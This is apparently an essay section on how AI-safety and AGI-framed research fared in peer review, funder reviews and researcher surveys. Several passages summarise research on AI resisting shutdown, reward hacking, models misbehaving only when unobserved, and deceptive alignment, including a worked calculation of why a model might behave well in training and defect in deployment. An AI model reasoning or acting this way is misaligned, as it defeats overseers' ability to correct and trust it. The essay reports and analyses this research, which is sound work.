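The paper's route to publication was ordinary for philosophy. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented a version at the Formal Epistemology Workshop, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version in 2020, with Levinstein, an academic philosopher, now listed first. Other philosophers have discussed functional decision theory, including some who reject it. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) mention it as a rival that agrees with evidential decision theory about one famous puzzle.

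A philosophy journal rejected a second paper on the same theory, "Functional Decision Theory", by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, after a round of revisions. One of the paper's referees published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems. He distinguishes his reasons for thinking the theory is wrong from his reasons for thinking it struggles to gain traction in academic philosophy. Both papers defended the theory to philosophers, but they had different co-authors, arguments and journals, and any of these differences could explain why only one succeeded.

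### Open Philanthropy's reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned reviews of MIRI's work to help decide how much money to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five papers or results that it considered especially noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as external reviewers. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, also wrote reviews. All four had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that year, so they had already argued for a different way of doing safety research.

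The outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email explaining the plan. The outside reviewers were to assess the reasoning, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for "understanding of reasoning under deductive limitations", but not for reducing AI risk. The advisers were to assess how much the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would help with AI risk. So nobody asked the outside reviewers to accept or reject an argument about superintelligence.

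Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisers.

| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | An important milestone, exceptionally well written | Impressive or a meaningful step, but probably not a problem that practical AI will face |
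| *Inductive Coherence* | Correct or defensible, but poorly motivated and too slow to compute | Well written, but does little for safety |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Gaps in the proofs, unrealistic assumptions, little new | Limited novelty, and does not address the main obstacle |

The first paper is about software that checks a proof before it installs a new version of itself. By Gödel's theorem, a sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the software cannot simply trust any proof that its successor accepts. The paper uses a tower of systems in which each level can verify the one below. Stronger assumptions allow a tower with more levels, which lets the software update itself more times. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The main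 reservation was that the authors had not yet tried the method on real self-updating software.

The other two papers are about predicting the results of calculations before finishing them, and the outside reviewers were much less impressed. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* pointed out that its algorithm takes double-exponential time, and that someone who had to decide quickly could not tell how good the algorithm's current estimate was. The same reviewer did not see why the paper's definition picked out the right properties, and complained that the authors "do not seem to be thinking about these motivational issues". Another reviewer wanted natural examples in which the method works better than earlier methods. One reviewer of the paper on delays wrote that a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

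None of the five outside reviewers objected to superintelligence or AGI. They did complain that the two weaker papers said too little about why anyone should want the results. The advisers also noticed how little the papers said about AI. One wrote that *Inductive Coherence* does not "even suggest" that it is addressing safety. If the main reason for studying a problem is that future AI systems may face it, an author who leaves that reason out to keep the framing neutral has to supply another.

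The grain of truth problem and Death in Damascus were already studied in game theory and philosophy, and proof-checking software has its own research community. The particular questions in *Inductive Coherence* and the paper on delays had no such existing audience. One outside reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area of *Inductive Coherence* but found the specific problem uninteresting.

These reviews are weak evidence about the effect of framing, because the reviewers knew that the papers came from MIRI. At least one had looked at other MIRI papers and concluded that the authors had "no real computer science sensibilities". Most of the technical criticisms would apply however the papers were introduced.

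Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI's public communication about value alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. This supports the idea that framing matters, but the grant page gives no examples, and the criticism concerns MIRI's manner as well as its arguments. Open Philanthropy judged the research overall to be "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the first paper as a notable exception. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a third of the $1.5 million a year it had considered.

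### MIRI's reply, and a second opinion on logical induction

Soares agreed with much of the criticism. He did not find either of the two weaker papers especially compelling on its own. They interested him because one respected logical relationships between statements, the other learned from statistical patterns, and the obvious methods for doing each did not fit together. Combining their advantages led to logical induction. He also defended the slow, double-exponential algorithm as progress, because the existing ideal theories of induction cannot be computed at all.

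Soares contested some technical points. One outside reviewer had asked why the paper on delays did not use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with good records. Soares replied that an example in the paper was designed to make that method fail. In the example, a single coin toss decides a long run of outcomes. If it lands heads, the forecaster who always predicts heads builds an excellent record, and the method comes to rely on that forecaster, although the next coin is just as likely to land tails.

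His deeper disagreement with the advisers was about AI. He thought it would be very hard to align smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reason, and that basic research could change which kinds of system people build first. He also said that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit established methods in computer science, and called the results "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". Such work would be harder to review under any framing.

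Soares had predicted the lukewarm response before the reviews began. He expected most outside reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to find the mathematics correct but to wonder whether it was hard and what problem it solved. He was less accurate about the proof-checking paper, which, as he remembered it, "strips out the AI motivation entirely". He gave it only a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it received the most favourable one.

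He was more optimistic about the grain of truth paper, which he gave at least a 40% chance of a good review, but it was not among those reviewed. A MIRI representative wrote in the forum discussion *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?* that the grain of truth paper was the only one MIRI had sent that was written with academic outreach in mind. The reviews therefore do not cover the paper that would have best tested a neutral framing.

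MIRI had not yet written up logical induction when Open Philanthropy commissioned the outside reviews, so none of those reviewers assessed it. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI considered the result more impressive than its older work, but wanted to see the write-up first. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. Its advisers were still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance.

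*Logical Induction* had much the same neutral framing as the two papers it grew out of, so it more likely got a better review because its result was stronger than because its framing had changed. But this reviewer was already interested in AI safety and may have seen a purpose in the problem that the earlier outside reviewers did not.

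## Papers that kept the AGI argument at machine learning conferences

Unlike MIRI's neutrally framed papers, two later papers submitted to machine learning conferences explicitly stated their motivation, which was the possibility that very capable machines would take power away from people. NeurIPS published one in 2021, and ICLR published the other in 2024, after an earlier rejection.

### The power-seeking theorem

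*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) sets out to clarify a disagreement over whether highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had argued that they would, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computing resources to prove a mathematical conjecture. Others, including the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun, suspected that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. The paper examines what an agent would do if it behaved optimally, and makes no claim about when AI might seek power on a large scale.

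By power they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. To measure the power of a state, one considers many possible reward functions and works out the best total reward an agent could get from that state under each of them. The state's power is an adjusted average of these totals:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

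Here *V*(*s*) is the best total reward the agent can get from state *s*, γ is the discount on future rewards, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent gets the same reward forever, so its power is the average of one random draw, or 0.5. If it can settle permanently in the better of two states, its power is the average of the higher of two draws, about 0.67. If it can either stay where it is or go back and forth to a neighbouring state, it can get a better neighbour's reward only every other step, so with a discount of 0.9 its power is about 0.59.

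The main theorem is about how many goals would lead an agent to keep its options open. For example, a robot might end up switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden, and then stay there forever. It maximizes only its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Being switched off is the best outcome in two of them, and the robot avoids shutdown in the other four.

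The proof starts with any arrangement of rewards that makes shutdown the best outcome, then swaps the rewards for shutdown and the kitchen, which makes the kitchen best. Every arrangement that favours shutdown is therefore paired with one that favours staying on, and the arrangements that favour the garden are left over. With 1,000 places to settle besides shutdown, and a different reward for each outcome, shutdown would be best in only one in every 1,001 arrangements.

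Turner and colleagues prove this for any environment where one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another. They apply the result to a moment in the video game Pac-Man when a ghost will kill the player if the player goes left. A dead player can reach no other outcomes, while a player who goes another way can still reach thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour not going left, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score. A related result suggests that an agent in a room with a vase will usually not break it immediately, because breaking it would reduce the agent's options.

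The result has several limits, most of which Turner and colleagues point out themselves:

- The theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but designers do not choose rewards at random. Soares and colleagues, for example, were looking for an unusual utility function that would make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. The theorem makes such functions a minority but does not rule them out.
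- Seeking power is not always optimal. In one example, a path with a power of 0.75 is the best choice for only a third of reward functions. The alternative has a power of about 0.67 but is best for the other two thirds, because the more powerful path is a detour.
- An agent may not know how to use its options. By the main definition, anyone who can choose a lottery ticket has the power to win, since one of the tickets will win.

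An appendix addresses the lottery problem by replacing the best possible behaviour with the best behaviour the agent knows about. Suppose there are five final outcomes with random rewards between 0 and 1, and two of the outcomes are extremely hard to find. An agent that acts randomly has a power of 0.5. Its power rises to 0.75 once it can reach the three easy outcomes, and to about 0.83 if it learns to reach all five.

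Turner and colleagues do not claim to have proved that superintelligent AI will seek power, and they say nobody yet understands formally whether agents that seek power in their sense tend to take it from others. The theorems are therefore much better evidence that many goals conflict with being switched off than that a machine would try to rule people.

### Earlier versions and Turner's later doubts

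An earlier version was titled *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. Its abstract warned that a power-seeking agent would have an incentive to behave undesirably, including by "rationally preventing deactivation and correction". The NeurIPS abstract omits this warning but still mentions environments where people can shut down or destroy the agent. It also names the symmetries that produce the result, and no longer limits the theory to environments where each action has only one possible outcome.

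The claims also became more cautious. An earlier version presented acquiring resources as a consequence of a theorem, while the published paper presents it as a conjecture. But the motivation hardly changed. Both abstracts begin with speculation that capable agents would seek resources and power, and then mention the sceptics. NeurIPS's page lists the paper under theory, and under reinforcement learning and planning, with no keyword for safety.

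MIRI researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had already tried to formalise the same idea in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which they presented at an AAAI workshop in 2016. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* treats this paper and the NeurIPS paper as examples of one kind of theorem, and asks how much such theorems tell us about how likely AI is to threaten humanity's existence soon. Both papers are about why very different agents might pursue power, so the AGI framing alone can't explain why one appeared at a workshop and the other at a leading conference. The NeurIPS paper came five years later, used the standard model of reinforcement learning, and had authors from three universities.

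NeurIPS accepted the paper, which shows that a paper could open with Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments and still be accepted if it also contained theorems. The reviewers may have found that motivation convincing, or they may have judged only the mathematics.

Turner later came to doubt that the theorems mattered. In May 2023 he added a note to his forum post about them, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of reward. In the theorems, the agent's goal is the reward function, which it pursues perfectly. In deep learning, reward mainly serves to adjust the network during training, and the trained network need not have reward as its goal.

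The follow-up work Turner recommends drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and treats reward more realistically. It also appeared at NeurIPS and includes an explicit warning that future training methods may produce agents that seek power over humans.

Turner is more severe in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where he says he "misdirected thousands of hours" on power-seeking theorems. He blames a widespread belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward. This means he came to reject the paper's account of learning, which would have looked familiar to most NeurIPS reviewers, and not its focus on very capable AI. He also warns that anyone who tries to adapt the older problems of MIRI and Bostrom to deep learning is "in for a bad time".

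### An argument from deep learning

Richard Ngo's forum post *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) introduces the alignment problem to people who know machine learning, and describes itself as a translation of earlier arguments into the context of deep learning. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) developed it into a conference paper of the same title, which criticizes most earlier writing for relying on abstract concepts from classical AI or discussing deep learning only informally.

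Ngo and colleagues use the vocabulary of machine learning, but their motivation is still AGI. They assume that developers will build AGI much as they built ChatGPT, by training a large network on existing data and then fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that AGI trained this way could have three dangerous properties.

The first property is a more sophisticated form of reward hacking. People reward behaviour that looks good to them, whether or not it is good. In one experiment, an agent trained to grasp a ball learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. A more capable model might also know what its supervisors check. Ngo and colleagues call this kind of knowledge situational awareness. The model could then misbehave only where it expected nobody to notice, and punishing the misbehaviour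 that people caught would reinforce this strategy.

Ngo and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions about its own architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly. Earlier tests of other models had been inconclusive. The result shows that a model can have knowledge about itself, but not that it would use this knowledge to deceive anyone.

The next step concerns goals. In the paper, a network has a goal if it represents possible outcomes and consistently chooses actions that it predicts will bring about some of them. Training could reinforce the wrong goal in three ways:

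- People may make the same mistake repeatedly. If supervisors reward answers that match their own false beliefs, the model could learn to be convincing instead of truthful.
- The model may focus on the feedback itself, for example on the number that a supervisor records. This is the route to reward tampering.
- Something may accompany success without being the point of the task. Many tasks require resources, so a model could learn to want resources for their own sake.

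Ngo and colleagues expect capable models to pursue such goals in situations well beyond those in their training. They give the example of InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions in English but also followed them in French. They think a more advanced model might similarly extend a goal to longer periods or more ambitious plans.

The last property is power-seeking, for which they cite the theorem by Turner and colleagues. They also write that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that theoretical agents disable their off switches, but omit the hopeful half of that result, that a robot uncertain about a person's wishes has a reason to leave the switch alone.

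A model that seeks power may hide this during training. Suppose a model scores 1 point, by its own standard, for each step on which it pursues its own goal, and nothing for a step on which it does what people want. Training lasts 100 steps and deployment lasts another 1,000. If the model misbehaves immediately, it scores 1 point before training changes its goal. If it behaves well throughout training, it scores nothing for those 100 steps and then 1,000 points during deployment. A model that considered only the next step would misbehave and training would correct it, while one that planned further ahead would behave well until deployment. Ngo and colleagues call good behaviour for this reason deceptive alignment.

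This only works if the model can notice when training is over. In one test, GPT-4 was asked whether news articles could have been part of its training data, and it answered correctly for every article. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the test covered only the data from the first stage of training, so it did not show that GPT-4 could distinguish fine-tuning from use.

*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, an essay about the paper, accepts most of the argument on reward hacking but questions whether AI systems would develop goals of very broad scope. A parent who wants to look after their children needs some money but does not want unlimited resources. Similarly, an AI system that runs a company might make strategic plans without trying to control the world. Ngo and colleagues point out that humans extended narrow ancestral goals, such as approval from a few neighbours, to people across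 the world. The essay replies that humans are a single example and that nobody knows exactly why their goals broadened.

### Rejection, revision and acceptance

According to the same essay, reviewers liked the paper but the chair rejected it as "too speculative". The essay does not name the conference, but an archived forum thread, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper, whines on twitter*, identifies it as ICML. The thread's title makes clear that it is not a reliable guide to the reviewers' reasoning.

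If the essay is right, this is one of the clearest cases in which an AGI argument counted against a paper. But by "speculative", the chair may have meant either that AGI was not a fit subject for a machine learning conference or that the paper drew large conclusions without new theorems or experiments to support them. Turner and colleagues had already published a paper with proofs on a closely related hypothesis at NeurIPS, so this paper's lack of technical results is at least a plausible part of the explanation.

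Ngo and colleagues posted eight versions of the preprint between August 2022 and May 2025. Their description of the danger changed along the way.

| Date | Text | Claim about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Ngo's forum post | Without substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals |
| Early version with co-authors | Ngo and colleagues | AGIs "could learn" such goals, and might "irreversibly undermine" human control |
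| September 2023 | Ngo and colleagues, preprint | AGIs "could learn" goals that conflict with human interests |
| 2024 | Ngo and colleagues, ICLR paper | Examines how difficult it is to align "hypothetical AGI systems" |
| March 2024 | *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, preprint | AGIs "could learn" goals that conflict with human interests |

The ICLR abstract is the most cautious of the five. It begins with the achievements of existing deep learning systems and describes the work as a position paper (one that argues for a view instead of reporting new results) reviewing emerging evidence. It omits the March 2024 preprint's general warning about what could happen without substantial effort, though the argument is the same.

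The ICLR version also added tests of GPT-4, which cannot have been in the February 2023 preprint because OpenAI released the model the following month. It also contains a section defending "pre-formal" analysis. Ngo and colleagues admit that people should be cautious about phenomena nobody has clearly observed or formalised, but argue that neural networks are hard to inspect, that new abilities can appear with little warning, and that progress is fast enough to make waiting dangerous. A note in the same section describes the contribution as mainly conceptual, as is typical of ICLR position papers. These passages answer the charge of speculation, though Ngo and colleagues may not have written them in response to the rejection.

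ICLR accepted the paper with AGI in its second sentence and a conclusion about large-scale risks from misaligned AGI, so the topic was not an absolute barrier in 2024. The paper's two submissions had more in common than most pairs of papers, including their authors and central argument. But the accepted version had new tests and different reviewers as well as softer wording. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also given researchers more reason to take capable AI seriously. Nobody can tell from one rejection and one acceptance which of these changes led to the acceptance.

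The essayist wanted the paper to speculate more by including concrete stories about how disaster might come about, and offers one in which many AI-run firms with modest goals gradually leave people with no control over the economy. Such stories would persuade some readers, but the essayist concedes that a conference that had found the original paper too speculative would probably not have welcomed them.

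### Goal misgeneralisation

A related idea reached ICML with different vocabulary and new experiments. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and his co-authors argued in a theoretical paper that training could produce a network with a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. They called the problem of preventing this mismatch "inner alignment". In 2022 ICML published experiments on "goal misgeneralisation". In one, as Ngo and colleagues describe it, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was useful. When keys outnumbered boxes in the test, the agent was still competent but performed the wrong task, collecting keys it could not use. Researchers can observe this behaviour without first establishing that the network has an objective inside it. Because the name, the definition and the evidence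 all changed together, it is hard to tell from the paper's acceptance what effect the name had.

### Alignment in the conference programme

A 2019 ICLR workshop on safe machine learning accepted 35 papers, only five of which were about long-term safety. Even many researchers interested in safety were evidently working on nearer-term problems. It is unclear from the number of accepted papers whether reviewers disliked long-term work or received little of it.

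Position papers now have a recognised place at the large conferences. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) to its position paper track without review, which implies a total of about 970. For another 123, it asked for evidence that people had contributed substantially to the work. Both measures enforced the track's policy on using AI to write papers and did not concern the papers' subjects. Such a track suits an argument like Ngo's better than a process that expects new theorems or experiments, although reviewers can still find an argument too speculative.

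Alignment has also become familiar enough for conferences to reward criticism of it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) received an Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML. It argues that governments can use alignment methods, such as selecting training data, learning from human preferences and filtering a model's output, to censor and manipulate information. In their ICML slides, Ball and Hackemann say that this misuse is already happening but that alignment research remains essential. They recommend independent tests for political bias and suppressed information, public oversight where possible, and enough competition to prevent a few companies from controlling what people can learn.

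Christiano had worried that people would turn against alignment because companies used it to make chatbots inoffensive. Ball and Hackemann describe a more serious misuse of the same control over a model's behaviour, and they ask alignment researchers to discuss it in their own papers. Their award is good evidence that alignment is now an ordinary subject at ICML. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers have become more receptive to AGI, because their argument depends on what people can do with present systems. Surveys of researchers can test whether views on AGI have changed more directly than a list of accepted papers can.

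## Surveys, reading tests and the reliability of peer review

Accepted papers reveal only what a few reviewers at a time were willing to publish. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked machine learning researchers more directly which presentations of AI safety they liked. They contacted randomly chosen authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences, and about 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to the subject. The participants scored each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Their scores produced this order, with ranges where several pieces did about equally well:

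| Piece | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
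| Paul Christiano, *Current Work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 6–7 | No ranking | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical pieces to philosophical ones, especially those written by machine learning researchers for others in the field. In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and wanted the pieces to be realistic instead of speculative. Some disliked the focus on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe).

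The ranking fits a preference for a machine learning framing, but not perfectly. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so readers had less to disagree with. But Gates's talk, which is about alignment and existential risk throughout, came second. Cotra's essay did poorly even with "modern deep learning" in its title.

The pieces also differed in author, length and argument, and everyone received them in the same order. Participants probably knew that Gates, who was running the survey, had given one of the talks. One forum reader suggested keeping the texts and swapping the authors' names. Gates agreed that an author's standing seemed important but doubted there would be enough time, money and access to researchers to test it.

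The scores did not measure persuasion either, since a reader could like Steinhardt's posts and carry on working as before. Another commenter thought the participants preferred arguments for AGI safety that leave out the concerns about AGI. If so, they objected to the content, and better presentation would not remove that objection.

### What surveys call AI safety

Larger surveys have asked researchers how much priority AI safety should get, and the answers depend on how safety is defined. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about 17% of those they contacted, in the autumn of 2019. They defined AI safety research as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions".

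With that definition, 68% wanted society to give safety more priority. Three years earlier, 47% had said so in a survey by the research group AI Impacts. That survey described the field differently, which Zhang and colleagues warn may explain some of the increase. A later AI Impacts survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), allows a more informative comparison because it returned to the 2016 wording.

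| Year | Examples of safety research in the question | Wanted more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Interpretability, long-term existential risks, formal verification, policy | 47% |
| 2019 | Interpretability, robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, following the operator's true intentions | 68% |
| 2023 | The 2016 examples, with one on bias added for some respondents | 70% |

By 2023 a large majority supported more safety research even when the question listed existential risk as one of the subjects of that research. So by then, at least, the milder 2019 definition wasn't needed to get a majority. However, a respondent who cared only about interpretability could also have answered "more", so the figure doesn't measure support for work on AGI.

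The 2023 survey tested the effect of wording by randomly showing respondents either the old definition or the same definition with an extra example about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. Across 1,329 people, the average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If about half saw each version, the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.11 standard deviations, so the test would probably have detected a modest effect.

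This is the cleanest evidence on framing in any of these surveys, because nothing else in the question changed. But it is very narrow, because the new example was one of five, both versions mentioned existential risk, and respondents gave opinions on society's priorities instead of judging a paper. Still, it gives no support to the idea that mentioning fairness makes AI researchers more favourable to safety.

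Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers how important it was to manage 13 problems over the next ten years. The five rated highest included preventing bias in criminal justice, making autonomous vehicles safe and preventing critical system failures. Researchers put significantly less weight than the American public on making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". So researchers were most concerned about specific harms in familiar settings, although these are different problems, not different descriptions of the same problem.

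### Russell's argument, and questions about extinction

The AI Impacts surveys also presented researchers with an argument about advanced AI from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the short 2014 text by Stuart Russell that Gates and Burns later used. Russell warns that a highly capable system will pursue the objective it has, which may not be the one people meant, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The surveys then asked whether this was an important problem, how valuable it was to work on now and how hard it was.

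*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 63% of respondents thought it less valuable to work on this problem now than on other problems in the field, and about 8% thought it more valuable. The share who considered it harder than other problems rose from one third in 2016 to 57% in 2023. In 2023, 41% called it very important and 13% placed it among the most important problems in the field, but respondents still did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems.

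Many researchers therefore accept that the problem is real and difficult but see no special reason to work on it yet. A reviewer with this view might give a paper on superintelligence a low score for significance without finding the subject disreputable. Framing the paper around machine learning would address that objection, since a fault in present systems is worth fixing now. Framing could plausibly affect reviews in this way, but the survey did not test it.

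The questions about extinction show that small changes in wording can affect researchers too. In 2023 the survey randomly gave respondents different versions:

- What is the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? (average 16.2%, median 5%)
- What is the probability that humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause this? (average 19.4%, median 10%)

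The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Yet respondents gave it a higher probability, as they had in 2022. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also cites a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events.

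These results suggest that more concrete wording is not always less alarming. Mentioning loss of control is more specific than mentioning "future AI advances", but it is also closer to an AGI framing, and it raised the estimates.

Researchers' concern has grown since then. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest took place in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10%. Only 10% of those invited responded, and the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

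That omission may matter. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. A paper with an AGI framing might therefore meet more resistance from academic reviewers, although 25 interviews are too few to measure the difference well.

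### Safety concepts that experts did not know

A reader may reject an argument about AGI or may not recognise its vocabulary. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with experience of machine learning how well they knew four safety concepts and four concepts from ordinary machine learning. Most respondents were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

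| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which the abstract mistakenly reports as the share who had heard of it.

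Although 63% of participants knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, 51% agreed with the idea it names, that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. More reviewers would probably understand a paper that replaced the technical term with a plain description, even if its argument was still about AGI.

Field found that people who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. He suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already find the risks implausible have less reason to read about them, and the sample includes safety researchers who know the terms because of their work. Most of the correlations are also weak. Knowledge of instrumental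 convergence, for example, accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

The study also included an experiment in which participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of rapid progress towards AGI, and an older essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies. The control was a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

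None of the texts had a clear effect on opinions. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, which fits the earlier finding that they trust established AI researchers. Random assignment makes this a better experiment than the one by Gates and Burns, but the texts again differed in author, argument and subject as well as framing. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

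### What researchers say about the divide

Some researchers have described their attempts to bring safety work to a wider audience. These accounts suggest what might put readers off, but the people in them were not chosen to be representative.

Gates and Burns cited Marius Hobbhahn's account of his conversations with more than 100 academics as one reason they had expected machine learning researchers to prefer technical material from their own field. Gates also took the account as evidence that an author's status matters. The account is therefore consistent with the reading test but has the same weakness, because a respected colleague's argument differs from a stranger's in more than framing.

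David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". In the same article, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. *The role of academia in AI safety* reports a similar reaction to arguments based on enormous numbers of future people, which made its writer feel "Pascal mugged", as if someone were using the size of the stakes to make him act on a tiny probability.

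Those complaints are about the AGI framing itself, whereas Krueger's own advice to safety researchers outside universities and large companies is mainly about how and where they publish. In *Publish or perish*, he recounts telling them to write proper papers and submit them to machine learning conferences. They replied that this was a lot of work and that they could already talk to everyone they needed to. Krueger thought they were missing people with useful expertise, and suggested that funders require them to produce work that outsiders can follow. He added that not publishing protects researchers from competition, a view he described as cynical.

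Several replies supported him. One commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who said they had never heard of the author or couldn't judge the claims without more mathematics or code. Another, who had moved from academia to mainstream machine learning research, found forum posts even harder to understand than academic papers. The unfamiliar format stopped these readers before they could object to superintelligence. If an author rewrites such a post as a conference paper and opens with the example of a household robot, the new format may help more than the example.

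The most detailed objection came from a commenter who worked on alignment and neuroscience. He agreed that explaining safety work to machine learning researchers deserved some effort, but doubted that conference papers were the best way to do it. He thought that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would at least halve the work they did on solving problems and explaining them to colleagues. The loss would be much greater if it affected which problems people chose. A researcher might drop a question that matters only for very capable systems because it has no convincing example in present ones. Presenting the work to machine learning researchers would then change its content as well as its framing, much as Christiano feared when he considered presenting his work as a way to prevent car crashes.

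The commenter also argued that a clear blog post without specialist vocabulary could reach as many machine learning researchers as a paper and take far less time. Others replied that he was unusually good at approaching people in another field, and that writing for reviewers exposes gaps and repeated work that friendly readers miss. Neither side had data on which researchers read blog posts and which read papers.

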